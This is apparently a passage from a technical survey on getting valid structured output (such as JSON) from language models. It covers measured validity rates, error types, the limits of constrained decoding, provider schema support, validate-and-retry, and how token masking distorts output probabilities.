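When a decoder samples, the chance of at least one format error grows with the length of the output and the number of calls. If each token has a 0.05% chance of breaking the format, a 150-token output is valid with probability 0.9995¹⁵⁰, or about 93%, and a 1,500-token output with probability of about 47%. If each call in a chain returns valid output 99% of the time, 20 calls all do so with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

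Both calculations assume that failures are independent and that every token, or every call, carries the same risk. In practice, almost any token is safe in the middle of a long string, while the first token of the answer, a closing quotation mark or a backslash is much riskier. Calls that use the same difficult schema also tend to fail together. In a chain of 20 calls that each succeed 99% of the time, the chance that all succeed ranges from 80%, if no chain ever has more than one failure, to 99%, if the calls in a chain always succeed or fail together. Assuming independence gives about 82%, which is near the low end.

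A similar calculation gives the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate when a test of n trials has no failures. A model with a true failure rate of p gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p ≈ 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above 0.3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure.

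In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol returned readable JSON in all 872 responses. If those responses were independent, its failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 0.34%, or about one in 290.

### Measured rates

The largest comparison of the same models with and without a mask comes from Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*. They gave six open-weight models mathematics, science and logic problems and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The main subject of their paper is accuracy, which a later section covers, but they also counted valid outputs:

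| Model | Valid without constraint | Valid with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.4% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64.6% | 90.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 40.1% | 91.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 91.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.1% | 86.1% |
| Average | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Lee and colleagues write that most models produce valid output at high rates without constraints. Their own numbers hardly support this, since three of the six models managed about 40% or less. Size helped the OLMo models but made no difference to the Qwen models. Without constraints, JSON was the easiest format, at 65.0%, and Markdown the hardest, at 46.5%. (Why the constrained figures fall short of 100% is a matter for the next section.)

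The conditions were harsh, though. The models sampled at temperature 1.0 from the whole vocabulary and could not reason before answering. One of the three prompt versions showed them examples of the format but not its grammar. The grammars were also stricter than the formats' names suggest. For instance, the XML grammar allowed no < or > inside the text, so a solution containing an inequality didn't conform. A developer who needs only ordinary JSON and samples at a lower temperature would probably see fewer failures.

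Verma's figures from August 2026 are the most detailed for commercial models. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models identified the people and things in a question, gathered facts about them, and then wrote an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema, stated only in the prompt, and Pydantic, a Python validation library, checked the result. After a failure, the program sent the error message back to the model and allowed up to three retries. The rates below are shares of all attempts, including retries.

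| Model | Attempts | Invalid | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | length |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | pattern |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | pattern |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | length |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | copied schema |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | code fence |
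| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | code fence |

Excluding Haiku, about one in ten first attempts was invalid. The differences among the best four models are too small to rank them, and one person wrote all the schemas. But even a 3.5% failure rate matters. If it held for every call and failures were independent, a chain of 20 calls without retries would succeed only about half the time.

A newer model can be worse at following a format than its predecessor. Verma found no code fences in 502 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but found them in 41 of 313 attempts by its successor, Sonnet 5. Developers who rely on trained format following therefore have to retest it with every new version.

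Other recent tests report much higher success rates, largely because their criteria are looser. *EHR-Bench* counts a response as readable if its parser can find a JSON object anywhere in it, with or without a code fence, and doesn't check the object against a schema. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 0.3% of responses and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 1.6%. MiniMax-M3 produced readable JSON in only 34% of its responses, while every other system tested did so in about 98% or more. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), which put the schema in the prompt and decoded greedily, all 21 models had a JSON pass rate above 84%.

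The complexity of the schema matters at least as much. *RL-Struct* reports a correlation of −0.65 between schema complexity (nesting depth and number of required fields) and validity for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting data from web pages, includes 408 test cases with a nesting depth of seven or more. On these, a fine-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters complied with the schema 85.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra complied 98.0% of the time, compared with 98.8% on the whole test. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.6 Terra, because it received the schema through OpenAI's schema mode, with strict enforcement off, while the small model generated plain text.

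Larger extraction jobs are still hard for leading models. In *ExtractBench* (2026), whose schemas cover material such as credit agreements and sports statistics, Anthropic's Claude models produced 12 to 15 valid extractions out of 35 without constrained decoding. These figures fit the compounding arithmetic, but complex schemas usually need long outputs too, so the figures don't show how much of the decline comes from length alone.

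### What goes wrong

The errors fall into five kinds. The table illustrates each with the `value` schema from earlier and lists how often it was the main error among the 1,126 failures in Verma's test.

| Error | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding text | a code fence or a sentence around `{"value": 42}` | 690 |
| Broken syntax | `{"value": 42,}` | 1 |
| Wrong type | `{"value": "42"}` | 0 |
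| Missing or invented field | `{"total": 42}` | 38 |
| Value outside its limits | `{"value": 42}` when the maximum is 40 | 397 |

Haiku produced most of the failures in the first row. In all 38 failures with missing or invented fields, the model copied the schema back instead of filling it in, and most of these came from GPT-4o.

The counts in the middle rows are low partly because the validator is lenient. In the mode Verma used, Pydantic converts quoted numbers into numbers and ignores extra fields. A strict check would reject both. Such errors occurred in other tests. Chavan saw quoted prices in the output of two small models, and AI4RA's test had a misnamed field.

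Broken syntax used to be more common. When Lu and colleagues examined failures on part of SchemaBench, 8% of GPT-4o's outputs and 36% of those from the small model MiniCPM-3 4B did not parse. A length limit can also cut off an output before its last bracket. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), the original parser could read only 3 of 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The others included prose, JSON embedded in markdown, and responses cut off at 1,024 tokens.

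The better models now fail mainly by writing values that break the schema's limits, such as text that is too long or identifiers that don't fit a required pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma checked the same 178 outputs against a schema with higher limits, the failure rate dropped from 15.7% to 5.6%. A failure rate therefore depends heavily on how tight the schema's limits are.

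A model can answer correctly in a format that the receiving program can't use. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave GPT-4o 1,319 school mathematics problems and asked for a JSON object containing its reasoning and its answer. It solved 95.7% of them, but none of its outputs was valid because it wrapped every one in a code fence. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, solved 88.4% and had no valid outputs, for the same reason.

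The 0% results from strict parsing. A few lines of code can remove a fence, and EHR-Bench's parser would have accepted these responses. Galeone and colleagues also work for the company that developed their proposed remedy, a tool that rewrites the prompt after failures. With the tool's prompts, 95.2% of GPT-4o's outputs were both valid and correct. For Gemma, the decisive addition was a rule against markdown. Verma's prompt already had such a rule, and GPT-4o never used a fence there. Haiku did, and it still used fences in 34% of attempts under a prompt that forbade them in capital letters.

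Other unreadable answers are harder to repair. When Galeone and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for advanced mathematics with answers in LaTeX, a notation full of backslashes, only 47.4% of its outputs were valid. JSON allows only certain characters after a backslash, and `s` is not one of them, so an unescaped `\sqrt` makes the whole document unreadable. `\f` is allowed and stands for a control character, so an unescaped `\frac` parses, but the program receives that control character followed by `rac`. A JSON mask would prevent the first error but not the second. Asking for plain notation such as `3/4` instead raised validity to 77.9%.

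One error can also hide another. Verma removed the fences from 681 failed outputs and validated what was inside. Only 48% passed, and most of the others had text over a length limit. The schema in the prompt included the length limits, but until the model dropped the fence, the error messages it received covered only the parsing failure.

Retrying still fixed most of these failures. Haiku's first attempt failed in 475 cases, and in 451 of them it produced a valid output within three retries. In the other 24, the same field was over its length limit in all four attempts.

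## When does constrained decoding still return invalid output?

Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the tool accepts the schema, the grammar matches it, the engine computes every mask correctly and the output finishes. Some failures come with a warning, but others return what looks like a normal answer.

| What goes wrong | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| The output reaches the token limit | An incomplete document, marked as cut off |
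| The model refuses the request | A refusal in place of the document |
| The tool rejects the schema | An error and no output |
| Preparing the grammar takes too long | An error and no output |
| The tool ignores part of the schema | A complete document that may be invalid, with no warning |
| The tool translates the schema wrongly | A complete document that may be invalid, with no warning |

### Cut-off outputs and refusals

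When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in August 2024, it said that output may not match the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request, if generation reaches the token limit or another stop condition, or if the model calls several functions in parallel. Developers can turn off parallel calls. The service also accepts only a subset of JSON Schema.

A mask can't prevent a token limit from cutting off the output, because it only rules tokens out and doesn't make the model finish in time. With a limit of five tokens, the earlier toy example would have stopped at `{"value":42`, without its closing brace.

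The endless newlines that Eleti recalled are possible because JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its parts, so a mask that follows JSON's rules never blocks another newline there. OpenAI's current guide warns of endless whitespace in JSON mode if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. Developers can also cause cut-offs by specifying text at which generation should stop. If that text occurs inside the document, the output ends there.

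Under a plain mask, a model that would have refused in prose can only fill in the schema's fields, perhaps with an apology in one of the strings. OpenAI and Anthropic instead let a refusal override the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it with a stop reason but sends it with the same status code as a successful request, according to *Structured outputs*, its current guide for developers. A program that checks only the status code would try to parse the refusal as data.

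The schema itself can cause a refusal. Anthropic's guide says that a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may do so, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

### Rejected schemas and timeouts

If an engine can't enforce part of a schema, the safe response is to reject the schema. Anthropic does this for length limits on strings, among other constraints. In Verma's test of prompted models, the most common error of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was text over a length limit, so Anthropic's constrained decoding would not have enforced the rule they broke most often. Anthropic's Python library can convert a schema with length limits into one the service accepts and validate the response afterwards, which detects text that is too long but doesn't prevent it.

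Timeouts happen when a schema's grammar grows too large. Anthropic says each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and it allows at most 24 optional fields per request. If all 24 doublings applied to the same part, that part would become almost 17 million times larger. Anthropic also stops preparing any grammar after 180 seconds.

A rejection or timeout can lead to invalid output if the program resends the request without enforcement, because validity then depends on trained format following.

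### Masks that allow too much

Suppose a schema limits a list to three items, but the engine cannot enforce such limits. The engine could still accept the schema and build a grammar that allows lists of any length. Every mask would be exact for that grammar, but the model could return a list of four items, which is invalid under the schema.

Geng and colleagues looked for such gaps with the JSON Schema Test Suite, an official collection of schemas with examples of valid and invalid documents. They fed each document to the engines token by token, without a language model, and recorded whether the masks let it through. They call an engine under-constrained if it lets an invalid document through and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one. The table shows how many of the suite's 43 tested categories had each problem at least once.

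| Engine | Error when preparing the schema | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

These versions date from late 2024. XGrammar accepted nearly every schema but often enforced only part of it, while the other three usually failed with an error. A category counted if even one test failed, so the table shows how widespread the gaps were rather than how often a developer would run into them. Geng and colleagues consider under-constraining a legitimate strategy if the tool is open about it, since the model may follow the missing rule anyway. The developer then relies on trained format following for that rule.

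Anthropic documents that its own service doesn't guarantee the capitalization of values from a fixed list. If the schema allows `Conversation topic 3`, the output may contain `Conversation Topic 3`, and the response finishes normally with no error. A program that looks for an exact match could treat the value as unknown. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing such values.

Over-constraint rules out some valid outputs but doesn't make outputs invalid. A mild and very common form is generating the fields of a JSON object in a fixed order, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. Field order has no meaning in JSON, so a schema accepts any order.

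### Why constrained runs averaged 92% in *The Format Tax*

In Lee and colleagues' tests of six open-weight models, an average of 92.2% of outputs were valid with constrained decoding. The rate was 97.0% for XML, 96.2% for JSON, 94.3% for Markdown and only 81.4% for LaTeX. Lee and colleagues state that constrained decoding guarantees valid output by construction, but they do not explain why the measured rates were lower. They do explain why accuracy collapsed when a seventh model, gpt-5.4-nano, was constrained to formats other than JSON, but that failure concerns wrong answers rather than invalid output.

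The token limit is the most likely cause. Lee and colleagues capped each output at 8,192 tokens, and the grammars they print set no maximum length for the reasoning text. A model that starts repeating itself there can reach the cap without breaking a grammar rule. Small models are prone to such loops, which would fit the low rate of 86.1% for SmolLM3-3B, the smallest of the six models.

A model can also get stuck in more ways when writing LaTeX. The grammar requires balanced braces in the text and several closing commands at the end. A model that leaves a brace open can't finish, because the mask blocks the end token until the document is complete.

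The program that checked the outputs may also have applied slightly different rules from the grammar, or the engine may have computed some masks wrongly. Lee and colleagues used LLGuidance with fallback disabled, so the serving software could not have switched to a weaker engine unnoticed. The paper doesn't report how many invalid outputs ended at exactly 8,192 tokens, a count that would settle most of the question.

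### How many real schemas the tools handle

To compare tools, Geng and colleagues define three kinds of coverage, each a share of all schemas:

- **Declared coverage** is the share that the tool processes without rejecting the schema or crashing.
- **Empirical coverage** is the share for which the output in the experiment was valid.
- **True coverage** is the share for which the tool's constraints match the schema exactly, so that they allow every valid output and no invalid one.

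The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how far a developer can trust a tool that has accepted a schema.

Testing can't establish true coverage, because most schemas allow infinitely many documents. Geng and colleagues generated one output per schema with greedy decoding, so a grammar that permits invalid documents would still pass if the model happened to write a valid one.

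JSONSchemaBench contains 9,558 real schemas, but Geng and colleagues left 608 out of their experiments because those were too easy or too hard. They ran the four open-source tools with the same small Llama model as in their unconstrained test, and OpenAI and Gemini with the providers' own models. The 40-second limit applied separately to preparing the grammar and to generating the output. The first table gives declared and then empirical coverage, in percent. Kubernetes schemas describe server configurations, and Snowplow schemas describe analytics events.

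| Tool | Function calls | GitHub easy | GitHub medium | GitHub hard | Kubernetes | Snowplow | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 | 100 / 56 | 100 / 46 | 100 / 40 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 | 98 / 91 | 87 / 82 | 86 / 86 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 | 98 / 76 | 92 / 74 | 97 / 94 |
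| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 | 98 / 57 | 95 / 36 | 97 / 22 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 | 12 / 7 | – | 85 / 64 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 13 / 13 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

The second table gives the compliance rates, also in percent.

| Tool | Function calls | GitHub easy | GitHub medium | GitHub hard | Kubernetes | Snowplow | Washington Post |
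|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 65 | 38 | 13 | 56 | 46 | 40 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 87 | 69 | 92 | 94 | 100 |
| llama.cpp | 97 | 88 | 74 | 63 | 78 | 81 | 97 |
| Outlines | 96 | 83 | 40 | 6 | 58 | 61 | 23 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 87 | 66 | 41 | 58 | – | 75 |
| OpenAI | 100 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini | 100 | 88 | – | – | – | – | – |

Two of the rates for Outlines don't match the definition, which is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. That division gives 69% for the easy GitHub schemas and 38% for Snowplow, but the paper reports 83% and 61%.

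An eighth set, from the public JSON Schema Store, was hard for every open-source tool. llama.cpp did best, with valid output for 38% of schemas, against 21% for the model alone. Weighting all eight sets by size gives about 75% for Guidance, 68% for llama.cpp, 52% for the model alone and 47% for Outlines. Outlines therefore produced fewer valid outputs than the model did without any constraint. Geng and colleagues attribute this mainly to timeouts. Outlines supported features such as lists with a minimum or maximum length, but often needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process them. Many of its failures were therefore missing outputs, and a longer time limit would have reduced their number.

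By contrast, OpenAI and Gemini accepted most function-call schemas but few others, and nearly all the output for those they accepted was valid. Geng and colleagues conclude that these providers chose to implement only the features they could support reliably. The open-source tools and the commercial services used different models, so their empirical coverage isn't directly comparable.

The validator's settings affect these results too. JSON Schema has a `format` keyword for strings such as dates and email addresses. Validators ignore it by default under the current standard. Geng and colleagues turned the check on, so a tool that ignored `format` could fail their test even though it followed the standard's default.

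### From accepted schemas to valid answers

Coverage, compliance and completion combine by multiplication. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 requests, each with a different schema like those in the medium GitHub set, and uses Guidance with the small Llama model. Guidance accepts 790 of the schemas. At a compliance rate of 87%, about 687 of these lead to valid output. The compliance rate already includes outputs that ran out of time in the benchmark, so completion should cover only further losses. If refusals and a tighter token limit stop another 2%, about 674 valid outputs remain:

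0.79 × 0.87 × 0.98 ≈ 0.67

Each factor applies only to the requests that got through the previous stage, so the failures don't need to be independent. With OpenAI's early-2025 figures for the same set, the result is 0.13 × 0.92 × 0.98, or about 12%. Nearly all of the failures are rejected schemas, which the developer would discover on the first attempt.

Most applications reuse a few schemas. For a single schema, coverage is either 0 or 1. If the tool translates the schema exactly, coverage and compliance are both 1, so the rate of valid output depends only on completion. Under the assumption above, the application would get valid output 98% of the time, and the other 2% would be refusals or visibly incomplete output.

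### What the providers promise now

OpenAI probably supports more schemas today than it did in early 2025. Back then, it did not support limits on numbers and list lengths, or patterns for strings, which appeared in 1,829 of the roughly 10,200 schemas Geng and colleagues surveyed. OpenAI's current guide lists all of these as supported, except for fine-tuned models. In the guide, OpenAI promises that output will always adhere to the schema, apart from refusals and incomplete responses.

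Anthropic has named constrained decoding as its method of enforcing schemas since the documentation for its November 2025 beta, though secondary accounts of the method contradict each other. The service also adds an instruction describing the expected format to the prompt. Anthropic promises valid output "in most cases" and lists refusals, cut-off outputs and capitalization as exceptions. The guarantee covers the final answer and calls to tools that the developer has marked as strict, but not the model's thinking.

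| Feature of the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Components that contain themselves | Supported | Rejected |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported | Rejected |
| Length limits for strings | Not on the list of supported constraints | Rejected |
| Patterns for strings | Supported | Simple patterns only |
| Limits on list length | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
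| Optional fields | None, but a field may hold null | Up to 24 per request |
| Fields the schema doesn't name | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them |
| Size | Up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting | Limits on the size of the compiled grammar |

Both companies return an error for a schema they don't support. Developers can often rewrite it, for example by turning an optional field into a required one that may be null. The program that reads the output then has to accept null where it used to accept a missing field.

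Geng and colleagues' figures for Google come from a version of its software released in October 2024, so they don't show which schemas Gemini accepts two years later.

### Does validate and retry give a guarantee too?

*Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, argues that developers may not need constrained decoding for JSON Schema. Some popular constrained-decoding tools covered as little as 50% of its 9,558 real schemas, while a model that received its validation errors as feedback covered 95%. The feedback typically added one to three seconds per schema.

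The paper gives several reasons for the gap. Some are implementation faults, such as tokens that don't line up with the grammar's symbols and grammars with too many states. Another is that context-free grammars can't express every rule in real schemas. For example, a schema can require all items in a list to be different. No context-free grammar can express this when the items are free text, because whether an item is allowed depends on the exact text of every earlier one. A validator can check the rule by comparing the items once the list is complete. None of the six tools in JSONSchemaBench supported this rule in early 2025.

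The comparison makes validate and retry look somewhat better than it is. The 50% figure is for the weakest tools, and a validator doesn't reject schemas for being hard to compile. The method also works only if the model can correct its mistakes. According to the paper, language models may be unusually good at JSON Schema because they saw so much of it in training, so the result may not carry over to rarer formats.

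Validating each output and retrying on failure guarantees that no invalid output gets through, provided the validator is sound. This works with any model and catches cut-off outputs, refusals and wrong capitalization, all of which can get past constrained decoding. A sound validator is also easier to build than a sound grammar engine, because it only has to check a finished document, while the engine has to determine at every token whether the document can still become valid.

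A valid output may still never arrive, as happened for 5% of schemas in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*. Constrained decoding doesn't guarantee one either, because the output may never finish, but if the grammar is correct, that is the only way it can fail. Constrained decoding also helps when a program acts on fields as they arrive, which OpenAI's guide presents as a benefit of streaming. With an exact mask, the output received so far can always be completed into a valid document. A program that relies on validation at the end may already have acted on fields from a document that later fails.

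Constrained decoding works well with a validator. The mask makes the first attempt likely to succeed, and the validator catches truncated documents and violations of rules that the engine ignored. OpenAI advertises Structured Outputs as removing the need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses. That follows from the guarantee when the output is complete and the schema is fully supported. But a validator takes very little compute, and without one, a failure of either condition may go undetected.

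## What does masking do to the model's probabilities?

At a single step, masking keeps the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. Over a whole answer, it can turn a very unlikely output into the most common one. This happens when masking allows a token after which the model would rarely have produced a valid output without masking.

### Masked and conditional probabilities

Suppose a model writes two-token outputs, and only `ac` and `bd` are valid. The first token is `a` with probability 0.6 or `b` with probability 0.4. After `a`, the model writes `c` with probability 0.01, and after `b` it writes `d` with probability 0.9. Without a mask, the model writes `bd` 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time and `ac` 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.6% of the time.

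At the first step, the mask allows both `a` and `b`, because each can still lead to a valid output. The decoder therefore draws `a` 60% of the time. After `a`, the mask leaves only `c`, whose probability rises from 0.01 to 1. The decoder therefore outputs `ac` 60% of the time and `bd` 40% of the time, although the model without the mask assigns `bd` sixty times the probability of `ac`.

A developer could instead sample without a mask and throw away the invalid outputs. Of 1,000 samples, about 366 would be valid, 360 of them `bd` and 6 `ac`. These proportions are the model's conditional distribution, its probabilities given that the output is valid.

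| Output | No mask | Masked | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bd` | 36% | 40% | 98.4% |
| `ac` | 0.6% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Invalid | 63.4% | 0% | 0% |

In general, let p(w) be the probability of a complete output w without a mask, and let Zₜ(w) be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step t on the way to w. For a valid output of n tokens,

masked(w) = p(w) / (Z₁(w) · Z₂(w) · … · Zₙ(w))

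conditional(w) = p(w) / C, where C = Σ p(u) over all valid outputs u

Masking and the conditional distribution both give invalid outputs probability zero. The conditional distribution divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, so it keeps their ratios. Masking divides each output's probability by the product of the total probabilities the model gave the allowed tokens at each step, which is 1 × 0.01 for `ac` and 1 × 0.9 for `bd`. The boost is therefore largest for the outputs where the model, without the mask, would most likely have generated a disallowed token along the way.

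Greedy decoding has this problem too. With the mask, it chooses `a` first and then has to choose `c`, so it always returns `ac`, even though `bd` is by far the most probable valid output.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, produced the same effect with a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. They asked it for a binary string that ends with a 1, and without a mask it wrote one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only `00000` and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. With the mask, 30% of the outputs ended with a 1. The model gave 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and after a 0 the mask forced four more zeros, even though the model gave `00000` a tiny probability.

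### The missing look-ahead

To sample from the conditional distribution token by token, the decoder would need one more number for each candidate token. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. It is the probability, written c below, that the model would end up with a valid output if it continued from that point without a mask. The correct probability for the next token v is then

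q(v) = p(v) · c(text + v) / Σ p(u) · c(text + u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. In the example, c is 0.01 after `a` and 0.9 after `b`. The weights for the first token are 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which gives `a` 1.6% and `b` 98.4%. A mask is equivalent to rounding c up to 1 whenever it is above zero.

Nobody can compute c exactly for a realistic grammar, because that would require running the model on every possible continuation. The grammar's part of the calculation splits into small pieces, one for each rule, but the model's part doesn't, because each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens.

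Throwing away invalid outputs, known as rejection sampling, gives exact results without computing c. Validate and retry does the same if it repeats the original request unchanged and the decoder samples at random. (Adding an error message to the request would change the probabilities.) Each valid output takes 1/C attempts on average. That is 2.7 attempts in the example, but C can be very small. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B wrote test scripts for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 fitted the grammar. At that rate, each valid script takes about 250 attempts.

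### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues coined the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling valid outputs in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from the outputs it has already sampled.

The algorithm starts with c set to 1 for every allowed token, which is equivalent to masking. Suppose its first sample in the example is `ac`. While generating it, the algorithm records that the model gave 99% of the probability after `a` to tokens that the mask blocked, so it lowers its estimate of c after `a` from 1 to 0.01. For the second sample, `a` has a weight of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and `b` has a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the algorithm chooses `b` 98.5% of the time. Once it has also sampled `bd`, it corrects the estimate for `b` to 0.9, and from then on its samples follow the conditional distribution exactly.

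Park and colleagues proved that the estimates never fall below the true values and approach them as the number of samples grows, provided the model's outputs eventually end. But a real grammar has an enormous number of partial outputs, so convergence can take very long. Park and colleagues tested both methods with Mistral 7B, drawing 2,000 samples with each for 36 problems. ASAp had less error relative to the target than masking on string-manipulation programs (1.24 against 2.26) and on loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true while a program repeats a step (0.80 against 1.85). It had slightly more error on six sentence-parsing problems (0.16 against 0.11). For some problems, the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

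ASAp had a mixed effect on correctness. On one problem, it returned a correct program in 1,588 samples and masking did so in 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it was correct 69 times and masking 363 times, because masking happened to skew toward the model's most likely output. Overall, ASAp produced correct loop invariants 38% more often than masking but correct string programs 73% less often. Even perfect convergence would help only where the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. If `ac` were the correct answer in the example, samples from the distorted distribution would be correct 60% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the conditional distribution.

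*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains why ASAp can be slow. The algorithm can subtract an error's probability only after encountering that error. This works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. If there are many errors, their number grows exponentially with output length, and ASAp becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

### Faster approximations

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues replaced the growing record of past samples with a Markov chain, a procedure that repeatedly revises a single output. It works as follows:

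1. The decoder generates an output with an ordinary mask.
2. The program picks a position in it, keeps the text up to there, and generates a new ending with the mask on.
3. It accepts or rejects the new version at random, with a probability that depends on how likely the model considers each version and how likely the procedure was to propose it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and returns the current version.

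The simplest variant always starts again from the beginning. In that case the model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, which becomes

accept = min(1, Z(new) / Z(old))

where Z is the product of the allowed probabilities along an output, as in the formula for masking. In the example, Z is 0.01 for `ac` and 0.9 for `bd`. The program always accepts a change from `ac` to `bd`, but accepts the opposite change only about 1.1% of the time. After ten rounds, the share of `ac` has dropped from 60% to 2.0%, close to the correct 1.6%.

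The output is valid after every round, so the developer can stop at any point. More rounds never move the distribution further from the target. However, with ten rounds, the simplest variant generates eleven complete outputs to return one.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested three variants on problems from the earlier study. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. After ten rounds, the gap was 2.1 to 5.1 times smaller than with masking and 4.0 to 8.7 times smaller than with ASAp. The quantity they computed differs from the gap to the conditional distribution by an unknown constant, so these ratios are more reliable evidence of the direction of the improvement than of its size.

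They also used the samples for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to find bugs. They generated 100 starting inputs with each method and measured how many of the program's branches the fuzzer reached in an hour. For SQLite, the best variant reached 33.7%, compared with 28.3% for masking and 29.9% for ASAp. For an XML parser, the best variant reached 12.8%, compared with 10.7% for masking and 11.1% for ASAp. Fuzzing needs variety, so a distorted distribution should do most harm in tasks like this. But among the three variants, the ones closest to the conditional distribution reached slightly fewer branches, so closeness to the model's distribution can't fully explain the results. The experiments used one model and two programs, with one prompt for each program.

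Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use sequential Monte Carlo to develop many partial outputs at the same time. In its standard form, the method extends and weights each partial output, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. With 1,000 partial outputs in the example, about 600 would begin with `a` and 400 with `b`. At the second step, each `a` gets a weight of 0.01 and each `b` a weight of 0.9, so the total weights are 6 and 360, which are the correct proportions. More partial outputs require more computation. Loula and colleagues report that the method let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size, and they attribute the gains to a closer match with the conditional distribution.

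Other methods train a separate, smaller model to estimate c. Two of these, GeLaTo and Ctrl-G, handle only constraints that a finite-state machine can check and don't guarantee convergence to the right distribution, according to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues. The method in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) trains a small correction once, in advance, and applies it at each step. On a full SQL grammar, this method took 3 to 4 seconds per sample, while ASAp took about 84 minutes for a single sample. On a much smaller grammar for product data, ASAp took 18.9 seconds per valid sample, while masking and the trained corrections took between 1.7 and 4.0 seconds.

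If a small correction adds almost no run time, speed is no longer a good reason to accept the distortion. Removing the distortion would not necessarily make answers more accurate, though. In tests covered in the next section, Lee and colleagues found that masking token by token explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. They point out that research on these methods starts by assuming it is the main cause.

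### Why masking can't lower the chance of a valid correct answer

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) proves that masking never makes a correct answer less likely, as long as the answer satisfies the constraint. This seems to contradict all of the above.

The proof concerns the model's final answer, given a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning that the model has already written. Let y be the token sequence of the correct answer.

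1. Without a mask, the probability of y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
2. At each step, the mask allows the next token of y, because y is valid. It divides that token's probability by Zₜ, the total probability of the allowed tokens.
3. Each Zₜ is greater than 0 and at most 1, so the product of all of them is also at most 1.
4. The masked probability of y is its original probability divided by that product, so it is at least as high as before.

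Masking strictly increases the probability of y if it blocks a token with positive probability at any step in generating y. A language model gives every token some probability, so blocking any token at one of these steps is enough. A narrower constraint that still allows y blocks more tokens, which increases the probability of y further. For example, if a competition's answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, the schema can accept only those numbers.

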